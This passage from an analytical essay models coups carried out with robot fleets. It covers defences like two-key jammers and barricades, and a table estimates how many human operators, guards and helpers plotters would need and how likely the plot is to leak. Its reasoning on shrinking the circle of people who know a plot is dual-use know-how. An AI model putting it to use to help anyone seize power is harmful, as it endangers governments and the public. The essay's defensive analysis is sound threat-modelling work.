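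Haiti's gangs did not inherit any government institutions, but their fortified buildings, shelters and use of civilians as shields helped keep their leaders alive. Retaking their territory has so far required thousands of police and troops. A government that lost its main buildings to a robotic force might also need many people to retake them. It would already have an army and police force that it was legally entitled to command, so it would not have to recruit them in secret.

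Governments can make some defences less useful to whoever captures them. Jammers could require codes from two separate bodies, so that holding the building would not be enough to switch them on. Nothing similar works for a net or a steel grille. This is another reason to hold a building in the first hours, because once plotters have taken it, the government would be the side that needs infantry to get past the defences.

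### When would the plotters need more people?

The next table continues the example of 200 robots in action. It counts the operators and the 80 people guarding prisoners. Where robots cannot clear the barricades, it adds two shifts of four people at each of ten buildings, or another 80 people. The last column is again based on a 1 in 500 chance that each person reveals the plot. All these numbers are assumptions, and the table leaves out the people who maintain the stockpile.

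| Case | Operators | Guarding prisoners | Clearing barricades | Total people | Chance that somebody reveals the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 400 | 80 | 0 | 480 | 62% |
| Guards destroy robots, plotters use spares | 400 | 80 | 0 | 480 | 62% |
| Robots cannot clear the barricades | 400 | 80 | 80 | 560 | 67% |
| Same barricades, one operator for ten robots | 40 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 33% |
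| One operator for ten robots, which do all the other work | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 8% |

The plotters need no extra people if the defences only destroy machines and there are enough spares. They need more if the defences create jobs that robots can't do, if guards hold out long enough for the machines to need repairs, or if losses are so heavy that the stockpile needs many more helpers. They need fewer as each operator supervises more robots, so the total can fall even while the defences are working. In the fourth row, the barricades still force the plotters to find 80 extra people, but the plot is less than half the size it was with no defences and ordinary robots.

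These risks depend on how much the recruits know. Many soldiers in Turkey's failed coup said their officers had told them it was an exercise. People who don't know about a plot cannot reveal it, although they may refuse to continue once they find out. Plotters might also hire a company, as Haiti's government did, so that at first they would have to win over only its managers. The company's staff could still refuse on the day, as soldiers can.

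The same barricades matter more against a small plot than a large one. Adding 80 people raises the chance of exposure from 62 to 67 per cent for a plot of 480, but from 8 to 21 per cent for a plot of 40. Barricades would therefore be most valuable against machines that could nearly seize power by themselves, though they would no longer force plotters to recruit more people once robots could clear them. A government could find out how close robots are to doing so by barricading an empty office building and paying robot makers to try to get their machines inside.
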